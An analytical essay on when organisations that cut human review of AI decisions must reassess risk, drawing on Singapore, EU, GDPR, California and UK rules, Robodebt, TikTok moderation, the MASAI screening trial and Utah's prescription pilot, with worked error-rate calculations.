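The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, treats reliance on AI as something that can rise or fall by degrees. In *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), it described how banks rate the "risk materiality" of their AI. Most banks considered three broad factors:

- **Impact** covers the possible financial, operational, regulatory and reputational effects on the bank, its customers and others.
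- **Complexity** covers the nature of the AI and the novelty of its use.
- **Reliance** covers how much autonomy the AI has and whether people in the loop reduce the risk.

The rating determined how thoroughly a bank tested and monitored a system. Banks required an independent validation or review before deploying a higher-risk system, while most relied on a review by the developers' peers for a lower-risk one. Most also had a process for checking that old ratings were still appropriate.

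In draft guidelines of November 2025, MAS proposed that every financial institution consider at least impact, complexity and reliance when assessing an AI system's materiality. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* explains that the draft also distinguished inherent materiality, before an institution applies any controls, from residual materiality, which remains afterwards. If a bank counts human review as a control, dismissing half the reviewers of a lending system leaves its inherent materiality unchanged and raises its residual materiality. However, the bank must not count the same reviewers twice, once as a reason to rate its reliance on the AI as low and again as a control that reduces residual materiality.

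ASIFMA (2026), which represents about 150 financial institutions and related firms in Asia, objected to making complexity a main factor in the rating. It argued that risk comes from how a firm uses AI, how much the firm relies on it and what effect a failure could have. Australia's Robodebt scheme supports this view, because its software was simple and the harm came from what the government did with the results. Complexity still affects human review, since a caseworker can check a subtraction much more easily than a score that combines hundreds of variables.

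ASIFMA also asked MAS to clarify when a business process is "materially dependent" on AI, while warning against fixed thresholds that would override a firm's own judgement. A regulator will find it hard to satisfy both requests. A firm that wants to use its own judgement will need to write down in advance how large a reduction in human oversight it considers material, because otherwise it will be tempted to define "material" after making the reduction.

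MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that institutions should meet sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* describes sections 3 and 4 as requirements on oversight and risk management systems, and sections 5 and 6 as controls over the life of an AI system and the capability to run them.

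### When advice becomes the decision

Human review can shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. Suppose the benefits agency had rejected both plans, kept all twenty caseworkers and used the AI only for advice. At first, each caseworker reads a file for nine minutes, looks at the AI's recommendation and decides. Over two years, ten caseworkers leave and the agency does not replace them. The other ten each handle 100 claims a day, at four and a half minutes a claim. They begin to read the recommendation first, because it is usually right, and then look in the file for anything that contradicts it.

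In many cases the AI's advice has become the decision, even though a caseworker still signs every decision and the software, its settings and the written procedure have not changed since the first day. An organisation that reassesses human oversight only when it changes the software will miss this. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to update their impact assessments on a schedule as well as when a system's functionality or scope changes. The scheduled update is more likely to catch a gradual reduction in oversight.

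Three signs can suggest that a gradual reduction is under way, but each also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation | What to look at next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time falls | Staff know the screens better, or the claims are simpler | Staff skim the files | Whether hard cases still take longer than easy ones |
| Disagreement with the AI falls | The AI has improved | Staff defer to it, or have lost the skill to judge a file | How many known errors staff catch |
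| Caseloads rise | Better tools save time, or more of the claims are routine | Staff have too little time for each case | Minutes available per case, by type of claim |

Disagreement is the hardest of the three to interpret because it depends on the number of AI errors and the share that caseworkers catch, neither of which the agency can observe directly. Leaving aside false overrides, the number of disagreements is the product of the two. Suppose that in the first month the AI made 40 errors a day and caseworkers caught 90% of them, so they disagreed with it 36 times a day. Two years later they disagree nine times a day.

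One possibility is that the AI now makes only ten errors a day and the caseworkers still catch 90% of them, so one error a day gets through, compared with four at the start. The other is that the AI still makes 40 errors a day and the caseworkers catch only nine of them, so 31 get through. The agency's records would show nine disagreements a day either way, so it can't tell from them whether its claimants are safer than before or in much more danger.

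### Planting known errors

The agency can separate the two explanations by giving its caseworkers cases that it knows to be wrong. Airports use the same method when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage to see whether the screeners notice. For the agency, a test could work as follows:

1. Senior staff choose 50 closed claims, change the names and dates, and agree on the right answer to each without help from the AI.
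2. They attach a wrong recommendation to every claim, in the form the AI normally uses.
3. They mix these claims into the ordinary work over several weeks and make sure that no letter or payment can result from them.
4. They count how many of the wrong recommendations the caseworkers correct.

If the AI has improved and the caseworkers are as careful as before, they should correct about 45 of the 50 claims, compared with about 11 if they have stopped catching errors. Reviewing the 50 claims at four and a half minutes each takes half of one caseworker's day, plus the time to prepare them.

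Planting errors matters most when the AI is very accurate. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 claims, it makes one error a day, and caseworkers would need 50 working days to encounter 50 errors. Senior staff would also have to re-examine all 50,000 claims to find the errors caseworkers missed. With planted errors, the agency knows the right answers in advance, and the result does not depend on how often the AI is wrong. The agency can then distinguish a careful reviewer who approves many claims in a row because the AI is accurate from a reviewer who approves everything.

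The result may well fall in between. Suppose the caseworkers catch 30 of the 50, or 60%. Nine disagreements a day would then imply about 15 AI errors a day, of which six get through, compared with four at the start. The AI would have improved, but human review would have worsened enough that claimants face more uncorrected errors. However, 50 planted cases are too few to be sure. The true catch rate could plausibly be between 46% and 72%, so between about three and eleven errors a day could be getting through. If the caseworkers caught 120 out of 200, that range would narrow to between about four and a half and eight, and the agency could be fairly confident that more errors were getting through than at the start.

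False overrides would distort this calculation. If caseworkers wrongly changed only one in 200 of the AI's correct recommendations, about five of the nine daily disagreements would be caseworkers' mistakes. The agency can check for this by having senior staff reread those nine cases, which is much less work than rereading all 1,000.

The test can also make reviewers look better than they are. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, particularly if the people who write them choose obvious mistakes. Caseworkers who suspect a test may read more carefully for a few weeks. People also generally notice errors more readily when errors are common, so planting too many would raise the attention that the agency wants to measure. It is fairer to tell staff that tests take place, but not when. Some planted errors should copy mistakes that claimants have exposed on appeal, because the AI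 made those errors and caseworkers missed them.

When the catch rate is low, the agency can find out which part of oversight has failed by changing one part at a time. If caseworkers catch 60% of planted errors with four and a half minutes per file and nearly 90% of similar ones with nine, they know how to judge a file but lack the time, and more training would not help much. If the extra time makes no difference, the cause is more likely to be the information on their screens, a loss of skill or a habit of trusting the AI.

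## Why a reduction in oversight reopens the risk assessment

An impact assessment is a documented study of whom a system may harm, how, and which safeguards limit the harm. Managers rely on it when they approve an AI system. A reassessment trigger is a change that obliges the organisation to redo or update the study. New software is the obvious example, but a material cut in human review should count as well, even if nobody has touched the software. The argument for this has three premises:

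1. The managers approved the system on the footing that human review would catch some of its errors.
2. Reducing the review weakens that safeguard.
3. An approval holds only while the safeguards it relied on hold.

If all three premises are true, the managers have to reconsider the approval, though they may well decide that the system is safe enough with less review. The third premise is familiar from other fields. For example, a fire inspector's approval of a theatre with four exits doesn't cover the same theatre after the owner bricks up one of them, even if the auditorium is unchanged.

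### How much the risk changes

Suppose the benefits agency chose plan B, under which two caseworkers sign off all 1,000 decisions a day. The AI gets 4% of them wrong, and in a trial the caseworkers' quick check corrected half of those errors. About 20 wrong decisions a day still reach claimants, so the managers approved a system with an error rate of 2%. A year later the agency moves both caseworkers to other work. All 40 daily errors now reach claimants, which doubles the risk of a wrong decision to 4%, although a test of the AI alone would show no change.

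More generally, if the AI gets a share *e* of decisions wrong and reviewers correct a share *c* of those errors, a share *e* × (1 − *c*) of decisions stays wrong. Removing review raises that share to *e*, an increase of *e* × *c*, so the increase is larger when reviewers correct more of the errors.

| Errors that reviewers correct | Wrong decisions a day with review | Wrong decisions a day without review | Increase |
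|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | 40 | About a tenth |
| 50% | 20 | 40 | Twice as many |
| 90% | 4 | 40 | Ten times as many |

In the last row, the agency sends out only four wrong letters a day and receives few complaints, largely because its caseworkers catch 90% of the errors. A manager who looks only at the letters may conclude that the AI is right 99.6% of the time and no longer needs checking. The low error rate is therefore the evidence most likely to persuade the agency to remove the caseworkers.

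The effect of a partial cut is harder to calculate. If one of the two caseworkers leaves, each decision gets 27 seconds of review instead of 54, but the share of errors that the remaining caseworker catches may not fall by half. It could stay nearly the same or drop to almost nothing. The agency would have to measure it, for instance by planting errors and counting how many the caseworker finds.

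### A rule that mentions human oversight

Article 27 of the EU AI Act comes closest to writing the argument into law. It requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. The assessment has six elements:

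- the process in which the deployer will use the system;
- how long and how often the deployer will use it;
- the groups of people whom it is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- how the deployer will carry out human oversight;
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how it handles complaints.

If the deployer considers that any of these elements has changed or is out of date, it must update the information. The benefits agency's assessment would have described two caseworkers who sign every decision. Once they have moved to other work, that description is false and the agency has to correct it, even if the AI has not changed.

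The duty depends on what the deployer itself "considers" to have changed, and it has no deadline, so the deployer can update the assessment after it reduces oversight. The deployer must update the information but is not expressly required to decide again whether the risk is acceptable. An agency could rewrite the paragraph about oversight and leave the paragraph about risks unchanged. That would be hard to defend, because the level of risk depends partly on the oversight, but a regulator would have to read both paragraphs to notice. Deployers must notify the regulator of the results of the original assessment, but the article has no equivalent requirement for updates.

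Article 26 rules out some cuts to oversight. A deployer can organise its own staff, but it must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the instructions call for a person to check every refusal, the agency can choose who does so, but it can't drop the check, even if its assessment describes the new arrangement accurately.

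In July 2026 the EU reduced the paperwork for the rights assessment. Under the earlier text, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, this assessment would "complement" an existing data protection assessment. Deployers may now refer to the relevant parts of the data protection assessment or copy them in. But an organisation that describes its reviewers in one document and refers to them from another has to remember that both documents depend on the same staff.

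### Rules that cover it in general words

Other rules don't list a cut in human review as a trigger for reassessment, but their general wording is broad enough to include one. Article 35(11) of the GDPR requires an organisation, where necessary, to review whether it is still handling personal data in line with its data protection impact assessment. It must do so at least when the risk changes. A cut that doubles the share of wrong decisions changes the risk. The cut may also make the decisions solely automated, which Article 22 permits only on limited grounds. The agency could therefore find during the review that it is not allowed to make the cut.

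The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) require a business to review its risk assessments at least every three years. After a material change, the business must update them as soon as feasible, and within 45 calendar days at the latest. A change is material if it creates new harms to people's privacy, makes known harms more likely or more serious, or "diminishes the effectiveness of the safeguards". The listed harms include discrimination and lost economic opportunities, so a wrongful refusal of a loan can count.

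The first draft required the update "immediately". In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the CPPA explains that 45 days gives a business time to consult the employees concerned and work out how the change affects its harms and safeguards. But a lender with plan B's numbers that dismissed its two reviewers could make some 640 additional wrong decisions before its updated assessment was due, since 45 calendar days include about 32 working days. The example uses a lender because the rules don't apply to government agencies.

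A lender whose reviewers were doing their job properly may face a stricter deadline. The regulations define automated decision-making technology by whether it replaces human decision-making, so a lender whose loan officers analyse every application before deciding isn't using it. If the lender removes those officers, it begins to use the technology for a significant decision and must complete a risk assessment before it does so. A lender whose officers only clicked "approve" was already using the technology, so removing them changes an existing activity, and the lender has 45 days to update its assessment. This follows from the definitions, although the regulations don't give it as an example.

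The same definition explains why human review is missing from California's list of example safeguards. A draft of the list had included evaluating the need for human involvement. The CPPA deleted this after narrowing the definition, reasoning that uses with human involvement no longer needed this kind of assessment. The list is open-ended, so a business can still include reviewers as a safeguard, but nothing prompts it to.

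Section 9 of the UK's Online Safety Act applies to services on which users share content. Before making "any significant change to any aspect of a service's design or operation", the provider must assess how the change would affect the risk from illegal content. The assessment must consider governance, automated detection tools, and other systems and processes. Replacing human moderators with AI would count as such a change if it is large enough, though section 9 does not define "significant".

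Two international standards take a similar approach. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, including impact assessments at planned intervals and when the organisation proposes significant changes. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on carrying out these assessments. Neither is law, so they bind an organisation only if it adopts them or agrees by contract to follow them.

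| Rule | Trigger | Timing | Mentions human oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 27 | An element of the assessment changes or goes out of date | No deadline | Yes, as one of the elements |
| GDPR, Article 35(11) | The risk changes | No deadline | No |
| California's update duty | A material change, including weaker safeguards | Up to 45 days afterwards | No |
| Online Safety Act, section 9 | A significant change to design or operation | Before the change | No |
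| ISO/IEC 42001 | A significant change that the organisation proposes | When it proposes the change | No |

Assessing a change in advance matters more when it affects staff than when it affects software. An organisation can usually restore last month's version of a program in an afternoon, but it can't get experienced reviewers back that quickly once they have taken other jobs.

General wording can cover cuts in oversight that nobody foresaw, but a list of specific triggers can miss them. The US Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H*, part of a framework for assessing AI in criminal justice, calls for a full new assessment after changes to the system's functions, new uses or populations, performance problems, concerns about rights, or changes in law and policy. Suppose a police force stops having an analyst check an AI's matches. On the first day, this cut doesn't clearly fit any of these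 categories. It would come up at the annual reassessment that the framework recommends for substantial-risk systems, or earlier if somebody noticed the errors. The framework also expects the vendor to do the new assessment, and a vendor may not know that its customer has reassigned an analyst. Adding "a material reduction in human review" to the list would cover such cuts.

### Robodebt removed the officers' checks

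Australia was comparing welfare recipients' declared income with tax records years before Robodebt, but a mismatch then only started an inquiry. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), officers examined about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. Before the department raised any debt, an officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't explain the mismatch, required employers to supply details of the person's pay.

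Robodebt kept the comparison but removed most of the inquiry. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notifications a week, equal to the number of cases it had previously reviewed in a year. Recipients had to explain the mismatch online. If they didn't reply, or simply confirmed the tax figure, the system spread their earnings evenly over the period their employer had reported, often the whole year.

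That calculation could assign people income in fortnights when they had earned nothing. If someone earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half, averaging the earnings over 26 fortnights would give A$500 for every fortnight of the year. The system would then treat some of the benefit as an overpayment, though the law based entitlement on actual earnings in each fortnight. An officer could have cleared this up by phoning the person or the employer, but the software could only follow business rules "with no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", in the Commission's words, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

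According to the overview, the aim was to "reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement" on the department's side. The Commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in how the online phase calculated and notified debts, in a passage quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). This finding is harsher than the EDPS account, in which staff were supposed to validate notices but often passed them on unchecked.

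Robodebt supports the second premise, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reducing officers' role. The Commission listed five differences from the old process, and that reduction was the fourth. The first was that the department could now raise a debt using tax data that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed. Officers working under that rule would have made many of the same mistakes. In a 2015 trial, staff handled the cases manually, and the department still relied on the tax data when people didn't respond. Human reviewers protect claimants only if the rules let them look for the right answer.

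The department already had much of the evidence a reassessment would have needed. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients made contact, so officials could have predicted that averaging would determine the result for most people. By 27 January 2017 it had done so for 76% of those in the online phase, or 99,404 people. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Yet the department launched the scheme without properly evaluating the pilot. The proposal that went to Cabinet left out averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change, which removed the apparent reason for a reassessment.

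A Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimated that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The government announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero every debt that relied on averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

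### TikTok's moderators in London

In 2025 TikTok put more than 400 jobs at risk in its London trust and safety teams, which deal with harmful content. It planned to concentrate the work in fewer places and invest in AI moderation. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked how the company would protect users. According to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025), TikTok replied on 7 November that AI, third parties and specialist teams would make moderation faster and more effective, and cited its own analysis pointing to a "positive impact on user safety". The committee objected that TikTok had shared neither the data nor a risk assessment to justify this.

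TikTok disputed the criticism and said it would keep using both AI and human moderators. It cited its quarterly figures: of the violating content it removed, it had found over 99% before anyone reported it and removed over 90% before anyone viewed it.

These figures can't show whether the cuts are safe, because they cover only the content TikTok removed and leave out everything it missed. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 harmful videos, 990 found by its own systems and 10 reported by users. The proactive share is 99%, whether the platform missed ten other harmful videos or 10,000. Now suppose it cuts the staff who handle users' reports, and the remaining staff remove only five of the ten reported videos. The share rises to about 99.5%, while five more harmful videos stay online. The figures also come from before the proposed cuts, when the moderators were still working.

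A better test would be to have trained people judge a random sample of all videos, before the change and during a trial of it, and count the harmful ones that moderation had left up. TikTok's analysis may have included such a test, but the committee could not tell. Section 9 requires a provider to assess a significant change but does not require it to show MPs the result. In *Illegal content duties under the Online Safety Act*, the regulator, Ofcom, likewise tells providers to complete a risk assessment before making a significant change.

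TikTok could also dispute the second premise. If third parties and specialist teams take over the work of the London moderators, users may get as much human review as before. The number of jobs lost in one city doesn't establish how much review remains, but the loss of 400 jobs is surely enough to require someone to check.

### If the review never worked

A sceptic can argue that removing a review that never caught an error removes no safeguard. If plan B's caseworkers signed every decision without noticing any errors, claimants will receive 40 wrong decisions a day after the cut, just as they did before.

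This objection defeats the second premise, but it raises a larger problem with the approval. The managers thought they were accepting an error rate of 2%, and the real rate was 4% from the first day. An agency that defends the cut by saying the review was useless admits that its approval rested on a false figure, and it should have reopened the assessment earlier.

The objection succeeds fully only if the managers never relied on the review. Suppose they approved the AI at an error rate of 4% and kept the caseworkers for the first few months only to help claimants with questions. Then the first premise is false, and the approval still stands after the caseworkers are moved. Managers can easily claim afterwards that they never relied on the review, so the original assessment should include the number of errors they expected the reviewers to catch, even if it is zero.

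### If the review added errors

Reviewers can also make things worse through false overrides. Of the AI's 1,000 decisions a day, 960 are right. If the caseworkers correct 20 of the 40 wrong decisions but wrongly override 30 of the right ones, 50 claimants a day get the wrong result, compared with 40 if there were no caseworkers. The two effects balance at 20 false overrides a day, or about 2% of the 960 right decisions. Because an accurate AI gives reviewers few errors to correct and many right decisions to override, even a low rate of false overrides can cancel the benefit of review. A later section covers experiments on how often this happens in practice.

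Even when review adds errors overall, removing it can hurt some people. Suppose all 20 corrections were wrongful refusals that the caseworkers turned into payments, and all 30 false overrides were payments to people who didn't qualify. Ending the review would reduce the total from 50 errors to 40 and save the agency money, but it would also leave 20 more people a day without benefits they are entitled to. The managers might still choose to end the review, but they need to know more than the total to decide.

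If the AI's error rate has fallen from 4% to 2%, the agency has a good argument for removing the caseworkers, because the error rate would stay at the 2% it approved. The agency can make this argument in a short reassessment. The reassessment should include a recent measurement of the AI's errors by type of claimant, since a system can improve on average while getting worse for some groups, such as the self-employed.

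### If reassessment becomes a formality

A practical objection to the third premise is that organisations change their staffing all the time. If every change reopens the assessment, employees will soon update only the date without reconsidering the risks. Such an assessment may be worse than none, because managers can point to it when something goes wrong.

Limiting reassessment to material cuts in oversight removes most of the unnecessary work. The agency doesn't need a new study when a caseworker goes on holiday and a colleague with the same training takes over. The scope can also be narrow. The Online Safety Act requires an assessment of the proposed change's impacts, so a provider doesn't have to reassess its whole service. For the benefits agency, a useful reassessment could centre on a few numbers: the AI's error rate, the share of errors that reviewers correct, the share of correct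 decisions that they wrongly change, and the expected value of each after the cut.

In California, a person with authority to take part in the decision to start the activity must review and approve the risk assessment. The assessment's stated goal is to restrict or prohibit the activity if the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits, so a reassessment that could never lead to a refusal is a formality. Businesses must keep the original and updated versions for as long as the activity continues or for five years after completing the assessment, whichever is longer. An investigator can then compare what a business promised with what it later changed.

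Simplifying a risk assessment can remove information that later readers need. To reduce the burden on businesses, the CPPA dropped a requirement to explain how each safeguard addresses the harms in the assessment. A business can now list "staff review" without recording that the review is meant to catch wrongful refusals caused by irregular income. If someone proposes cutting the review staff two years later, people at the business may not remember which harm the staff were there to prevent.

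### Colorado drops impact assessments

Colorado's 2024 AI law required impact assessments, risk-management programmes and reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The 2026 act that replaced it removed all three requirements and relies mainly on notices and on the rights of people who receive an adverse decision. Davis Polk traces the change to a working group of industry experts, business representatives and consumer advocates, which the governor convened after the state had delayed the earlier law.

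There is a reasonable case for this choice. A rejected applicant may never see the company's impact assessment and can't use it to get a decision changed, whereas a human review can correct a mistaken decision. Individual cases can also expose problems that nobody predicted. And companies still have reason to check their systems to avoid liability, since Colorado's anti-discrimination laws continue to apply and the act divides responsibility between developer and deployer according to fault.

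But the act does not require a company to reassess when it cuts the people who check decisions *before* they take effect. It requires developers to tell deployers about material changes to a system. That helps when the software changes, but not when a deployer dismisses its own reviewers, which the developer would not know about. The cut may bring the company under the act, because the AI's output is more likely to affect the outcome when fewer people check it. The company would then have to give people notices and reviews after the event, but it would still not have to examine how the cut affected its error rate.

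Colorado's separate privacy law still provides for data protection assessments. The CPPA notes that the rules for these overlap significantly with California's, and it lets businesses reuse an assessment from another state if they add whatever is missing. A company that operates in both states may therefore keep assessing its systems, at least for the uses that California covers.

The agency's numbers illustrate the limits of relying on individual rights. With plan B's caseworkers in place, 20 wrong decisions a day reach claimants. If half are wrongful refusals and 5% of the people wrongly refused ask for a review, the agency receives 10 justified requests in a month of 20 working days, while 190 people who were wrongly refused never ask. After the agency removes the caseworkers, these monthly figures rise to 20 and 380.

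The increase in requests is a useful warning if someone counts them. California's regulations give numerous complaints about a system's risks as an example of a material change, so a business that receives them may have to update its risk assessment. Under Colorado's act, an organisation can correct all 20 mistakes one at a time and has no duty to investigate why the number rose from 10.

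## What an organisation must show before it cuts human review

The rules that call for a reassessment give much less detail on what evidence would justify cutting human review. An organisation has to show that its decisions will still be good enough with fewer people checking them. It can collect most of that evidence only while the reviewers are still working, because afterwards nobody will notice the errors they used to catch.

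### A reassessment step by step

Suppose the benefits agency has adopted the AI but kept all twenty caseworkers, who read every file for nine minutes and correct the AI's decision where they think it is wrong. It now wants to move to plan A, under which people read a random 100 of the day's 1,000 claims. A sound reassessment would have seven steps:

1. State exactly which review will end. Here it is the nine-minute reading of 900 claims a day before the letters go out.
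2. Measure what that review catches. Caseworkers record every change they make, and senior staff judge whether the change was right.
3. Run the AI alongside full review. For a month, caseworkers decide each claim without seeing the AI's decision, and senior staff settle any differences.
4. Estimate how many errors will reach claimants after the cut, in total and for each group that may fare differently.
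5. Cut in stages, for example to half of all claims, then a quarter, then a tenth.
6. Name the person who approves each stage.
7. Write down, before the first stage, which results will bring the review back.

The month of parallel decisions shows how often the AI is wrong, without the risk that caseworkers simply follow it. Senior staff should also reread a random sample of the claims on which the AI and the caseworker agree, because both may have missed the same letter. How well caseworkers correct the AI depends on how they react to its answer, so the agency needs to measure this from its records of ordinary reviews, together with planted errors, rather than from the parallel run.

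The person who approves a stage should not be the manager whose budget benefits from it. When an Australian government agency plans to use AI, under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment outcome*, an assessing officer makes a recommendation and a separate approving officer reviews it. If any risk is medium or higher, the assessing officer must complete a full assessment, change the project until the risk is low, or drop it. The benefits agency could use the same two roles for each stage of its cut.

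An organisation should decide in advance which results would bring back full review, because managers will be tempted to explain away bad results once they have spent the savings. Under plan A, caseworkers read about 2,000 random claims in a month of 20 working days. At the AI's usual error rate of 4%, they would find about 80 errors if they caught them all. The agency might decide to restore full review if they find more than 100 in a month. The count would pass 100 by chance in only about one month in a hundred, but it would do so about 97% of the time if the error rate rose to 6%. To be able to restore full review, the agency should give the caseworkers other duties during the early stages instead of dismissing them.

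### When reviewing a case pays

A review that catches errors may still cost more than it saves. Reviewing a case pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M*

The left side is the expected gain. The AI is wrong with probability *p*, the reviewer corrects a share *d* of those errors, and each correction avoids a loss *L*. The right side is the expected cost. Each review costs *c*. The AI is right with probability 1 − *p*, the reviewer overrides a share *f* of those decisions, and each of these overrides causes a loss *M*.

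Suppose the AI gets 4% of claims wrong, reviewers correct half of those errors, a review costs €5, and a wrong decision costs €1,000 whether the AI or a person made it. Whether review saves money then depends on how often reviewers overturn correct decisions.

| Per case reviewed | False overrides at 2% | False overrides at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from corrected errors | €20.00 | €20.00 |
| Cost of the review | €5.00 | €5.00 |
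| Loss from false overrides | €19.20 | €4.80 |
| Total cost | €24.20 | €9.80 |
| Net result | −€4.20 | +€10.20 |

Review does as much harm as good when reviewers wrongly override about 1.6% of the AI's correct decisions. An agency that has never measured this rate therefore doesn't know whether its review helps.

Review also becomes harder to justify as the AI improves. At a false override rate of 0.5%, review is no longer worthwhile once the AI's error rate drops below about 2%. This assumes reviewers perform as well as before, but people who rarely see errors are more likely to miss them.

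Human review can lose money overall and still be worthwhile for some types of claim. Suppose 50 of the day's 1,000 claimants are self-employed, and the AI makes mistakes on 10 of their claims and 30 of the other 950. With false overrides at 2%, reviewing everybody loses €4,200 a day, but reviewing only the self-employed gains €3,950 because the AI gets one in five of their claims wrong. The agency should therefore run the test separately for each type of claim before it decides which reviews to end.

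### What the cost test leaves out

The formula adds up losses regardless of who bears them. A wrongful refusal may cost a claimant €1,000 and save the agency the same amount, so an agency that enters only its own losses will conclude that correcting refusals is worthless. *L* has to include the claimant's loss. Even then, a €1,000 loss may inconvenience one household and lead to another's eviction. Cutting review can also lower the total loss while concentrating the remaining errors on one group, which may be unfair.

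The cost test also treats each case as separate. Robodebt's income averaging produced the same kind of mistake in a very large number of cases, and an officer free to question the method could have recognised it after reading a few files. Reviewing some cases can thus protect people whose files nobody has opened. The benefit of each extra review shrinks quickly, since an agency learns much more from its first hundred reviews in a month than from its tenth hundred. A failed cost test is therefore a reason to review fewer cases, but not to end review entirely.

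Some reasons for human review have little to do with catching errors. A claimant may reasonably want to explain their circumstances to a person and hear the answer from them, even if the answer is no. The GDPR gives people a right to state their view and contest certain automated decisions, and an agency can't deny that right because a hearing costs more than it recovers.

The argument from dignity supports some kinds of review more than others. A caseworker who signs a refusal after 54 seconds hasn't heard the claimant. If the agency stopped requiring those signatures and spent the time talking to claimants who asked for a conversation, it might treat people with more respect.

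### What a random sample can show

If reviewers find no errors in 300 randomly chosen cases, the agency can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and a higher rate would make it even smaller. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a good approximation of this upper limit, so 3,000 cases without an error support a rate below about 0.1%.

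The calculation is valid only if reviewers recognise every error in the sample. If they recognise half, the limit doubles to about 2%. Even an error rate of just under 1% would mean almost ten wrong decisions a day at the agency.

A sample of 300 claims gives little information about small groups. It would include about 15 self-employed claimants, and even if the AI decided all 15 claims correctly, its error rate for the self-employed could be as high as 18%. To show that this rate is within the 1% limit, the agency would need to check 300 claims from self-employed people, which is every such claim for six working days.

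A sample also describes only the period it comes from. The error rate may change when the provider updates the software, when parliament changes the benefit rules, or when a recession brings in a different mix of claimants. The agency should therefore keep sampling after it cuts human review and draw a fresh sample after any such change.

### MASAI: from two radiologists to one

Sweden's breast screening programme was a good place to test a cut in human review because two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The AI replaced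 one of the two readers for most women, but a radiologist still looked at every mammogram.

The researchers checked safety before the trial ended. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under double reading. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the researchers were checking whether detection had fallen. Radiologists with AI support recalled 2.2% of women for further tests, compared with 2.0% under double reading, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm.

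In the later results, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 without, a 29% increase, while radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, also reports 12% fewer interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. Some of these are tumours that the readers missed, so counting them helps measure errors that nobody noticed at the time. The benefits agency has no such measure for most of its mistakes unless it reinvestigates old claims.

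The 12% reduction was not statistically significant. The trial had a non-inferiority design, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers set in advance. An organisation that wants to cut review can use the same approach. It has to say beforehand how much worse its decisions may become, but it doesn't have to prove that they will improve.

MASAI supports the arrangement it tested, but it doesn't show that one radiologist working alone would do as well as two. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* points out, the software also gave the radiologists decision support. The trial therefore removed a reader and added an aid at the same time, and its results can't separate the two effects. It supports removing the last radiologist even less, because at least one radiologist read every scan in the trial.

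A software update can also change which women get a second reader. *Performance across different versions* compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. For interval cancers the figures were almost the same, at 45.0% and 44.5%. This update looks like an improvement, but a hospital could not have known that from MASAI. Testing the new version on stored mammograms before anyone relies on it takes relatively few resources.

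### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It covers 192 drugs, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or label, and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The AI then recommends a renewal or passes the request to a physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the plan for reducing physicians' review.

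| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no figure the AI has to reach. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce says that the company must demonstrate consistent safety before the next phase can begin, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot. Without a required figure, officials will have to decide what counts as consistent safety after they have seen the results.

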